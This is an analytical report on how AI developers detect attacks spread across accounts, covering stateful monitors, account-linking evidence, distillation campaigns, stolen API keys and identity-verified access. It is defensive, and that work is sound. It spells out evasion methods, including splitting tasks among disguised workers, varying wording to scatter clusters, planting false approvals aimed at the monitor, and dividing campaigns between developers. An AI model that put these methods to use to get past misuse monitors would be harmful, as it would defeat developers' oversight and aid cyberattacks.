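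Brown and colleagues recommended a stateful monitor, which uses evidence from earlier sessions to judge new ones. Their version tracked each user by a stable account, and they acknowledged that attackers might evade it by changing accounts.

A larger team, again led by Davis Brown, then built an attack that does this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a supervisor model that is given the whole goal and assigns each worker one small job, disguised as ordinary engineering. The supervisor was the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the workers ran on GPT-5.2. Alone, the supervisor solved none of ten hard capture-the-flag tasks. With ten workers it solved 37%, compared with 40% when it didn't disguise the jobs, so the disguise reduced its success only slightly. With 20 workers the rate fell to 20%, which suggests that attackers can't keep dividing a task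 without losing effectiveness. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about a fifth of these attacks, but nearly all of those that proceeded step by step within one session.

Weak evidence adds up quickly if the developer knows which sessions belong together. Suppose a certain kind of request is three times as likely in an attack as in ordinary work. One such request raises the odds of misuse from 1:9,999 to 3:9,999, which is far too low to justify a block. Ten of them from one group of accounts multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the probability of misuse to 86%, if each is independent evidence. But this calculation fails if the developer picked the ten most suspicious requests out of a million sessions, because any large body of traffic contains ten suspicious requests. The developer needs a separate reason to believe the sessions are connected.

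### Evidence that joins accounts

A developer can link accounts by traits they share, such as a payment card, or by the content of their sessions. Nearly every link could also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Possible sign of common control | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for many accounts | An employer or university pays for everyone |
| Network | Accounts connect from the same address | An office, campus or VPN gives many people one address |
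| Device and software | Accounts have the same unusual settings | Company laptops and popular coding tools come with identical settings |
| Sign-up pattern | Many accounts appear within minutes, or use disposable email addresses | A class signs up together; some people value their privacy |
| Timing | Accounts start, pause and change behaviour together | Customers share working hours, or a new model comes out |
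| Attackers' infrastructure | The same private server or domain appears in several accounts' prompts | Defenders are investigating that server |
| Tasks, code or targets | Accounts send similar prompts or work on the same victim | They use the same tool, take the same course or test the same company with permission |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives one of the fuller public lists of signals that link accounts. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. In the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, it found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

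OpenAI has described weaker signals. In a case called ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking attackers used temporary email addresses to open accounts for single sessions and made a small improvement to their malware in each, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*. Monitoring each account separately would have provided no history, but the repeated sign-up pattern was a clue. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Many ordinary customers do both, so an investigator would need much more evidence to connect two accounts.

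Chance matches between accounts become a serious problem at scale. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some trait. A developer with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 unrelated pairs share the trait, an average of one false link per account. Following chains of links makes this worse, since an investigator may connect A to C only because each shares something with B. If false links are random, chains start to join a large share of accounts into one group once the average exceeds one link per account. At two links per account, the group contains about 80% of all accounts. In practice, chance matches cluster in offices and universities, so the groups are smaller, but the same organisations come under suspicion repeatedly.

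Two rare traits are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. A shared card and a shared office network aren't independent, because a common employer explains both.

Resellers create a different kind of false link. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Payment and network data might correctly show that one reseller controls all the accounts, but not which requests came from the same attacker.

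Content can separate those requests, and it can also connect attackers whose accounts share no traits. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. The groups seemed unconnected and had their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. One affiliate built an online shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police site. When attackers used a victim's stolen API key, work on the same shop continued under that key, which linked the activity to the attacker even though the account data would have pointed to the victim.

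Matching text can be misleading evidence that accounts are linked when many people have the same reason to write it. Everyone who downloads an attack framework such as PentAGI starts with much the same prompts, and coding agents add identical instructions to millions of harmless sessions. Developers therefore have to remove this common text before comparing sessions. Defenders also ask about the same serious software flaw on the day it becomes public. A private server address in a prompt is a much better clue because it is rare, but it becomes less useful once it appears in a threat report and defenders paste it into their own sessions.

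### A monitor that remembers

The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* links accounts by content. It runs live, so it can refuse a request before the model answers. Each new request goes through five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the session so far, and assigns a suspicion score s between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into an embedding e, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
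3. The system finds the most similar cluster of earlier contexts. Each cluster has a centroid c, which represents its average position, and the similarity is the dot product ⟨e, c⟩: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. If the highest similarity is below a routing threshold τ, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one and moves its centroid slightly.
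4. The cluster stores suspicious contexts with their scores, drops exact duplicates and sorts the rest by suspicion.
5. If enough evidence has built up, a second language model, the cross-context monitor, reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier contexts and decides whether to allow it.

The cross-context monitor takes a lot of compute, so the system calls it in only two situations. The first is when the request's own score is high, but not high enough for an outright refusal. The second is when several moderate scores have accumulated in the cluster. To detect this, the system checks whether the sum of the k highest scores exceeds a threshold tuned on separate data. It also requires k earlier contexts above a minimum score, so that one very suspicious request can't trigger this rule by itself.

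In an invented example, embeddings have two numbers, τ is 0.80 and k is 3. Each centroid is the average of its members' embeddings, scaled to length one. The cross-context monitor intervenes when the three highest scores add up to more than 1.50 and at least three earlier contexts scored above 0.30. It also reviews any single request that scores above 0.75.

| Account | Embedding | Highest similarity | Cluster | Score | Sum of the cluster's three highest scores |
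|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.80) | No clusters yet | 1 (new) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| C | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.71 | 2 (new) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.92 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| E | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.93 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.55 |

For account B, the similarity is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96, so its request joins A's in cluster 1. C's request is too different, so it starts a new cluster. None of the five scores would trigger a review alone, but E's request brings the total for cluster 1 to 1.55. The cross-context monitor then checks E's request alongside the earlier ones from A, B and D. If it identifies them as stages of one break-in, it refuses E's request. The model has already answered the other three requests, so the developer still has to decide what to do about those accounts.

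The system is fast enough for live traffic because it matches each request against clusters. This normally takes O(dM + M log M) time per request, where d is the length of an embedding and M is the number of clusters. The first term covers the dot products and the second covers sorting the similarities. For a developer with a million stored contexts, 10,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, comparing a request with every centroid takes about 10 million multiplications, while comparing it with every stored context would take a billion. Regrouping everything from scratch by comparing all pairs would take about 10^15.

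The cross-context monitor is instructed to treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition in one session, and not to refuse a request only because it mentions vulnerabilities, bug bounties or patching. Twenty employees of a security firm testing the same client would still look a lot like a coordinated attack. The buffer contains scores, session identifiers and clipped text, but no payment or network data. A developer could add those, and proof that the 20 accounts belong to a known security firm would be particularly useful.

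### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers mixed distributed attacks into harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. One mixture had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. The standard and stateful monitors both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, so the comparison mostly isolates the value of memory.

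| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The most impressive result is in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns. In the middle rows, recall differs by about 11 percentage points, which is only five or six of the 50 tasks. Repeating the test with different harmless traffic doesn't make the sample of attacks more varied.

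Memory also led to earlier detection. The researchers counted the harmful turns an attacker completed before a refusal, or all the turns in the attack if the monitor missed it. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, their measure of the slowest cases fell by almost a third, from 37.2 turns to 25.4, but 25 turns may still be enough for an agent to get into a network. The stateful monitor also caught more campaigns than the standard one in this setting (85.0% against 68.3%), so some of the improvement may come from a lower threshold rather than from memory.

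A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. This standard is lenient, because the attacker can rephrase a refused request or send it from another account. The result would be more useful if it showed how often a refusal led the developer to the campaign's other accounts.

About 99% of requests took little longer than with a standard monitor, because few of them reached the cross-context monitor. The other 1% took noticeably longer. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

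According to the paper, the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't clearly show this narrowing, because the false positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. It does show that the stateful monitor itself performed worse at the higher traffic level, where it caught 85% of campaigns with a false positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 87% at a rate of about 3% at the lower level.

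More traffic would trigger more reviews of harmless activity. Suppose that 1% of harmless contexts get a moderately suspicious score by mistake, and that three such scores in a cluster trigger a review. A cluster of 100 harmless contexts then has an 8% chance of triggering a review, and a cluster of 1,000 has a 99.7% chance. The developer can require more evidence, but then a real campaign gets further before anyone notices. The developer can also use narrower clusters, which helps attackers who vary their wording, or discard old contexts sooner, which helps attackers who wait.

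Two features of the test probably made the monitor look more accurate than it would be in practice. A single attack system produced all the distributed attacks, so the fragments may have resembled one another more than a real group's would. The harmless traffic was mainly ordinary programming and web browsing, so the false positive rates give little indication of how often the monitor would wrongly flag penetration testers. The test's policy also treated capture-the-flag exercises as forbidden, although students and professionals routinely do them for legitimate reasons.

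### Six testers and 1,159 user IDs

The researchers then had six red-teamers attack successive versions of the stateful monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike real attackers, they had full access to the monitor's design, could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment, and could erase its memory and start again. But each tester could work with a separate copy of the memory, so the monitor probably didn't have to find the attacks among other customers' traffic.

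The testers found two weaknesses. First, changing file names or vocabulary could scatter a campaign over several neighbouring clusters, so that none accumulated enough evidence in time. The researchers responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters instead of just the nearest one. Second, ambiguous contexts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms by making later requests look worse than they were. The final version removes duplicates, ranks contexts by suspicion and passes only the strongest evidence to the cross-context monitor.

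Some testers attacked the cross-context monitor itself. It reads text that customers wrote, so an attacker can plant false approvals in that text. The system caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). That leaves a large gap, which a developer could start to close by separating customers' text from trusted information.

The system also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The paper reports no comparable total for attacks spread across accounts, which the monitor was built to detect.

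Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers who found a promising wording reused variations of it, even after they changed user IDs. The more related material the monitor had from other sessions, the more often it flagged a new attempt. Additional material from the same conversation helped only at first. An attacker who disguises every fragment well or has a strong jailbreak can still finish part of a task.

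### Clustering after the fact

Developers can find more patterns if they don't need an answer within seconds. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation. The system then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Another model gives each group a title and description, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

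Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the time. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. The test covered common topics, such as programming or writing, and doesn't show that Clio would find a small campaign.

Clio's privacy rules would also have hidden small campaigns. For general research, Anthropic discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, gives an example cut-off of 50 conversations, which would exclude a campaign with ten accounts and 40 conversations. For safety work, Anthropic therefore turned off the minimum size and the privacy audit of the summaries, linked the results to individual accounts, and let only a small number of authorised staff see them.

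Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which Clio helped identify coordinated accounts. One network generated search-engine spam, though none of its individual conversations broke the rules. Another used the same complex prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and a third group resold access to Claude. Clio grouped several of these attempts by meaning, where a simple search for matching text would have missed them because of their formats. Staff investigated each group before removing accounts, as Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a Clio cluster.

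Analysts also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers. They looked for groups of conversations that the classifiers flagged often but a separate model rated harmless, and found several made up of security-related programming questions. This kind of clustering remains a good way to find monitors that have been interrupting people doing defensive security work.

Clio is poor at detecting rare misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. It finds patterns that many conversations share, so a single serious attack may be grouped with hundreds of harmless programming sessions. Misuse may still be present when Clio finds none. The later stateful monitor also uses embedding and clustering, but its designers considered repeated reclustering too slow and expensive for live traffic.

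Analysts can also start from a known case, as Anthropic probably did when it traced and banned successive accounts belonging to GTG-1002. They take something distinctive from a confirmed attack, such as a server address or an unusual piece of code, and search other accounts for it. If a search for a server address returns 40 accounts and 36 show separate signs of the same break-in, analysts can reasonably take new clues from those 36 and search again. If a search for a phrase from a popular tool returns 9,000 accounts and a sample shows almost no misuse, the phrase is useless as a link. Analysts should stop expanding the search when the link is the only evidence against new accounts.

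This method is slow and depends on someone finding the initial case, but it can connect a handful of sessions that Clio would miss. The three approaches work well together. A live monitor can stop some attacks and supply initial cases, investigators can trace the rest of each campaign, and periodic clustering can reveal types of abuse that nobody thought to look for.

### Campaigns to copy models

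Large distillation campaigns provide the best field evidence that developers can link accounts. These campaigns spread traffic over many accounts for reasons similar to those behind cyberattacks, although they don't involve breaking into a victim's network. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who tried to extract the model's protected reasoning. This is the internal record a model produces while working through a task, and it can help a competitor reproduce the model's abilities.

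Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

| Campaign | Accounts | Volume | Evidence the developer disclosed |
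|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on Claude | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Identical patterns, shared payment, coordinated timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI on Claude | Hundreds, of several types | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax on Claude | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million exchanges | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |
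| July 2026 campaign on OpenAI's models | 4,000 users, then 15,000 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | A similar extraction pattern across users |

The 24,000 accounts in the three Claude campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges each. In the OpenAI case, users averaged four prompts each over two days. A per-account request limit low enough to stop that campaign would also have stopped ordinary customers, so OpenAI had to recognise that the requests resembled one another.

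The evidence for who ran the campaigns is weaker than the evidence for coordination. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but said it wasn't clear whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and names the types of evidence behind them, but readers can't examine the data. A developer can justifiably block a coordinated network without knowing who runs it, but it needs better evidence before publicly accusing a company.

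Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models quickly, so the switch alone would be weak evidence of coordination, but a simultaneous switch by accounts already linked in other ways makes common control more likely.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic again included distillation among the types of misuse it had disrupted. The only misuse in the report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation case. A developer's newest model may therefore attract people who want to copy it before it attracts known cyber attackers.

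OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) treats detecting campaigns and protecting individual requests as defences that reinforce each other. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI removes thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, sometimes as whole networks. The goal is to make copying slower, more expensive and less productive, which is more realistic than stopping it altogether.

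The number of bans is a poor measure of success because, as with Anthropic's sample of banned accounts, a rise may only reflect better detection. Banning an entire network also cuts off every customer falsely linked to it. A developer could check for false links by having investigators review a random sample of banned accounts without telling them how the system linked the accounts.

Cyber campaigns are harder to link than distillation campaigns. A company that wants training data needs a huge number of answers, usually on a few subjects and in a repetitive format. Someone breaking into a company may need only a few dozen sessions, and the content of those sessions changes as the attack moves from scouting to data theft. Detecting a network with 15,000 users therefore suggests that a developer can catch large operations, but it doesn't show that the developer would notice an attacker with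 ten accounts.

### Campaigns that cross company boundaries

All these methods work only if enough of a campaign passes through one developer's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers increasingly appeared to be using several AI models. In September 2026, three US agencies described distillation campaigns that used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that the companies behind the campaigns sent their requests directly, through cloud providers and through resellers.

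An attacker can keep each part of a campaign below the threshold for review by dividing it between developers. Suppose each developer investigates only after its monitor finds five suspicious contexts in a cluster, and an attacker produces 12. If three developers see four each, none of them investigates. Sharing information could help, although a developer usually has to recognise part of the campaign before it knows what to share. If an open-weight model supervises the work, as in the experiment with GPT-5.2 workers, the complete goal may never reach any of the developers.

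Real traffic is also far larger and more varied than any published test. Even in 2024, people sent Claude millions of messages a day, whereas the larger mixture in the stateful monitor's test contained about 27,000 harmless conversations. The lowest false positive rate reported for that mixture was 1.47%, at which a developer would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Real attacks are probably so rare that nearly all the alerts would be false, and the published results don't show how many campaigns the monitor would still catch at a much lower false positive rate. Until someone measures this, it is more defensible to run the monitor on traffic that another monitor, which uses less compute, has already marked as related to cybersecurity, and to send its alerts to investigators.

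## Stolen, resold and verified accounts

When a thief takes over a customer's account or API key, the payment card, sign-up record and company name are still the customer's, so links to other accounts may reveal nothing. But the way the account is used usually changes, and the developer or the customer can detect this by comparing its current activity with its past activity.

### A baseline for one account

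A baseline describes how an account normally behaves, and can include its volume, active hours, network location, tools and types of task. A program that summarises support tickets might send similar requests from one server every three hours, while an engineer works irregularly and runs long sessions on hard problems. A change that is normal for the engineer can therefore be alarming in the program's account.

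Tracking more traits catches more thieves but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks five traits, each of which looks unusual by chance on 1% of days. With a million active accounts, about 49,000 would trigger an alert every day. Requiring two unusual traits on the same day would reduce that to about 980 if the traits were independent. They aren't, since a customer on a business trip changes both location and working hours.

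Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway that businesses can use to route their staff's requests to AI models. In *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, Lu, Johnson and Kumar describe how it flags unusual spending. For each user, the system finds the 95th percentile of session costs over the past 30 days, the amount that 95% of sessions do not exceed. It raises an alert when a new session costs more than twice that amount and also more than the 99th percentile for the whole company, which was $200 in Cloudflare's own traffic.

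Suppose an engineer ran 40 sessions in the past 30 days. The 38th cheapest is at the 95th percentile of cost. If that session cost $110, the engineer's threshold is $220. The table applies the rule to three invented users.

| User | 95th percentile | New session | Multiple | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket-summarising program | $5 | $50 | 10 | No, below the $200 minimum |
| Engineer | $110 | $190 | 1.7 | No |
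| Engineer | $110 | $260 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Heavy user | $400 | $700 | 1.8 | No, less than double |

Lu and colleagues justify personal baselines with the example of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50. As the first row shows, Cloudflare's $200 minimum would suppress that alert. A company could set a lower minimum for automated programs, whose costs vary less than people's.

A thief can also stay under the threshold. Twenty sessions a day at $150 each would cost the engineer's employer $3,000 a day without triggering an alert, so the company also needs a limit on daily totals. Spending is a good signal of large-scale resale, but even a daily limit would miss a careful attacker who needs only a few dozen cheap sessions to break into a network.

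A rolling baseline can also come to include the thief's activity. If a thief runs three $260 sessions on the engineer's account and nobody responds, the account has 43 sessions and the 95th percentile is now the 41st cheapest. If the engineer's own sessions all cost less than $260, that session is one of the thief's, and the threshold rises from $220 to $520. The system should therefore leave flagged sessions out of the baseline until someone has explained them.

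New accounts have no baseline. A developer can compare them with other new accounts or give them low limits at first, but many honest customers start with a large project. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who exploit the missing baseline after breaking into companies' cloud systems. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one of them repeatedly created and deleted service accounts. Each account was gone before it had much history, so only a company-wide baseline would have shown the change. In several other incidents, the company had never activated the AI services that the attackers used, so the baseline was zero and any activation should have raised an alarm.

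The crudest thefts are easy to spot. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, about 17 per second. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a small team whose bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours. Almost any threshold would have caught that increase if someone had set one and could act on the alert.

### Three weeks on a victim's key

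In a more difficult case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks, while its owner paid for the computing. With that key they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One affiliate also kept building the stolen-card shop that later helped link the activity.

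The owner's normal use of the key determines which signals would have stood out. If the key served a customer-support product, the developer could have seen the task, and probably the tools, change on the first day, since support software doesn't need to probe another company's network. A new network address would have been further evidence that the key was stolen. If the owner was a security firm, the same requests might have looked routine.

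The owner might not have noticed the misuse from its monthly bill, which could have arrived after the three weeks were over and might not have shown an unusual total. A better check is for the company to log every request it sends and compare the log with the developer's usage records. Any request that appears only in the developer's records came from somebody else, however small the volume. The owner also had a reason to replace its keys as soon as it discovered the original break-in.

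The developer was therefore better placed to notice the attack, while the owner was better placed to confirm that it wasn't authorised. Messaging the owner to ask whether it had started testing a French retailer's network could have settled the matter without a ban. The developer should send such a message to a contact the customer registered beforehand, since a thief may control the account's current email address.

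METR (2026) describes a similar theft from the key owner's perspective. In March 2026, an attacker took a key from a researcher's personal cloud machine and used it for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day, but it didn't stand out because METR was used to running huge evaluations and seeing odd errors. The developer had provided the credits free of charge, so there was no bill to alert anyone, and keys of this kind could not have a spending limit. METR eventually realised that the extra usage didn't come from any evaluation, revoked access and told the developer. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and now monitors keys for unusual use.

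In a third, even longer case, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, according to Anthropic. The attacker rotated requests among the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. A volume threshold is least useful in this situation, and a change in the tasks a key is used for is most informative.

Decoys can provide a faster warning. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes planting fake cloud credentials that raised an alert when anyone tried them. Over six days, thieves took 53 and tried to use each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. False alarms should be very rare, because no honest program has a reason to use a decoy. But a decoy only helps if the thief finds it, and a thief who copies one real key from a running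 program may never see it.

### The market in resold access

Many stolen keys end up with resellers. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found services selling AI access for 70 to 90% less than official subscription prices. Customers pay in cryptocurrency and receive a key for the reseller's own server, which forwards their requests to the real model. The attractions include low prices, anonymity and access from countries where the developer doesn't sell its models.

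Fake sign-ups are one source of cheap access. A service called Poison Claude collected accounts with $100 in free Amazon credits, pooled them and charged customers 5 to 15% of the official price per token. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in only $5 to $15, so a sign-up check that cost the reseller more than that per account would remove the profit.

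Okta recommends passkeys, cryptographic login credentials that replace passwords, and has not yet seen one used in the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may have had no need to defeat passkeys while other sites didn't require them. Okta's data does suggest that the fraud is heavily automated, since 251 network addresses produced more than 105,000 attempted sign-ups at one AI video company in about a month (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*).

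Hijacked accounts are the other main source. Kirk, who works at Okta, examined a batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, plus dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the login page, including any second login step. In one of Google's cases, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited access while running up almost $1 million in costs for the company whose access it had stolen. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals now specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it.

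Resale makes every baseline less informative. If an attacker adds 40 sessions a day to an account that normally has 20, the account's volume triples. If the attacker instead uses a reseller with 900 customers who each run 20 sessions a day, the same 40 sessions add about 0.2%. The developer sees the reseller's server instead of each customer's location, and the combined traffic covers all hours and many kinds of work. A service such as Poison Claude also spreads requests over a pool of accounts, so one customer's work may appear under several of them.

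Mixed usage on a single account can reveal a reseller, since a personal subscription that is busy all day in six languages is probably used by more than one person. But a legitimate company whose app serves thousands of people shows a similar pattern, so developers need to ask such companies to attach a pseudonymous identifier for each end user, although resellers could supply false ones.

Many people who use resold accounts are not attackers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where official access is restricted. Cutting off a reseller also interrupts these researchers' work. Buyers may not get the model they pay for, as 11 of the 24 model connections tested in the study failed an identity check. Anthropic describes a group that sold "Claude"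 access but secretly used another model and installed software that stole the buyers' real Claude credentials for resale.

### Trusted access

Identity checks examine who the customer is rather than the customer's traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot that relaxed some restrictions on dual-use requests, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", for customers the company had checked.

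The programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue level is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red is for authorised penetration testing and vulnerability research. As of late November 2026, OpenAI listed the following access:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
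| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Approved customers have to turn on the looser setting, and some safeguards still remain. They are not allowed to resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

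Individuals must also have a paid plan, extra account security and at least one physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. A security key holds a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to answer a challenge at login, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. OpenAI doesn't accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager instead.

The rule makes sense because, beyond a certain point, protecting approved accounts is worth more than making the application harder. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 10 attackers apply, and the check admits 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. That gives 9,500 good accounts and one bad one. If thieves then take over 0.1% of the good accounts in a year, they gain nine or ten verified accounts, compared with the one that an attacker obtained by lying.

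The physical key protects only the login, so it doesn't stop a thief who steals an organisation's API key or copies a session token after the user has logged in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also requires API requests to come from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

Anthropic separates access by product instead, with Fable for the public and Mythos for approved organisations. This is simpler to explain and audit than OpenAI's grid of models and levels. OpenAI's system offers more to independent researchers, who can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue approval changes nothing on its newest general models. Both companies mainly reserve looser access to their strongest models for organisations they have vetted.

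### What a check cannot prove

A successful identity check is evidence of who applied for an account, but it doesn't establish what that person will do, who will use the account later, or whether a target's owner has agreed to an attack.

Checking professional credentials can prevent only some misuse. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a group that included two Chinese undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security role at another. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A developer that treated a record of rewarded reports as proof of good faith could have approved this person.

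Criminals can also use a real person's identity. Anthropic describes attackers who sent victims to a fake verification site that relayed a genuine identity check. When a victim passed the check, the attackers captured the documents and the approved session. The report doesn't show that this method has defeated an AI developer's checks, but the method isn't specific to other industries.

Restricting access to a model also makes the organisations trusted with it more attractive targets. One Russian-speaking group stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. It never reached the model. METR, which has access to unreleased models, also came under sustained attack in May 2026 from people who may have wanted that access.

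Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring. Recording each security test's targets and dates, and the customer's authority to run it, would also help. The developer could then compare the agent's actions with that record. A customer could lie in the record, but specific details are easier to check than a general claim to be a penetration tester.

### Costs for privacy and small teams

Verification requires sensitive data. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would use an outside company, Persona, to check some new accounts with a government identity document and a live selfie. A leak of these records would be much harder to repair than a leak of passwords. People who work under authoritarian governments may avoid a service that keeps a record tying their names to their questions.

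Developers can reply that most customers don't need looser cyber safeguards and so needn't apply for them. They could also avoid holding applicants' documents. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests that an independent body could accredit qualified experts. Researchers would then prove their identity once instead of to every developer. But the accrediting body would become a valuable target, and it might still favour people with conventional careers.

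Small teams have less time for applications and fewer ways to recover from a mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Blue users after an error in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI pledged $10 million in credits for defensive work when it started the programme, but it sought teams with a proven record, so the credits do little for newcomers.

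The best reply to these complaints is that without a trusted-access programme, developers may block everyone more strictly. That is a good argument for having the programme, but it doesn't justify unexplained rejections. Developers could give rejected applicants a reason that doesn't expose the fraud checks, and let a person review disputed cases.

Monitoring inside a business also intrudes on employees' privacy. Cloudflare plans to sort employees' prompts into categories, and Lu and colleagues say this would expose personal use of AI as well as possible data theft. Companies can limit the intrusion by starting with costs and times, and reading prompts only after an alert. Cloudflare's current system flags accounts for an administrator and doesn't block anyone, which is sensible because the signal often has an innocent explanation.

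### Who should watch what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) argues that each party should secure the parts of an agent system it controls. The brief is about agents that customers use in good faith, but the principle also fits stolen accounts.

| Party | Best evidence | Main duties |
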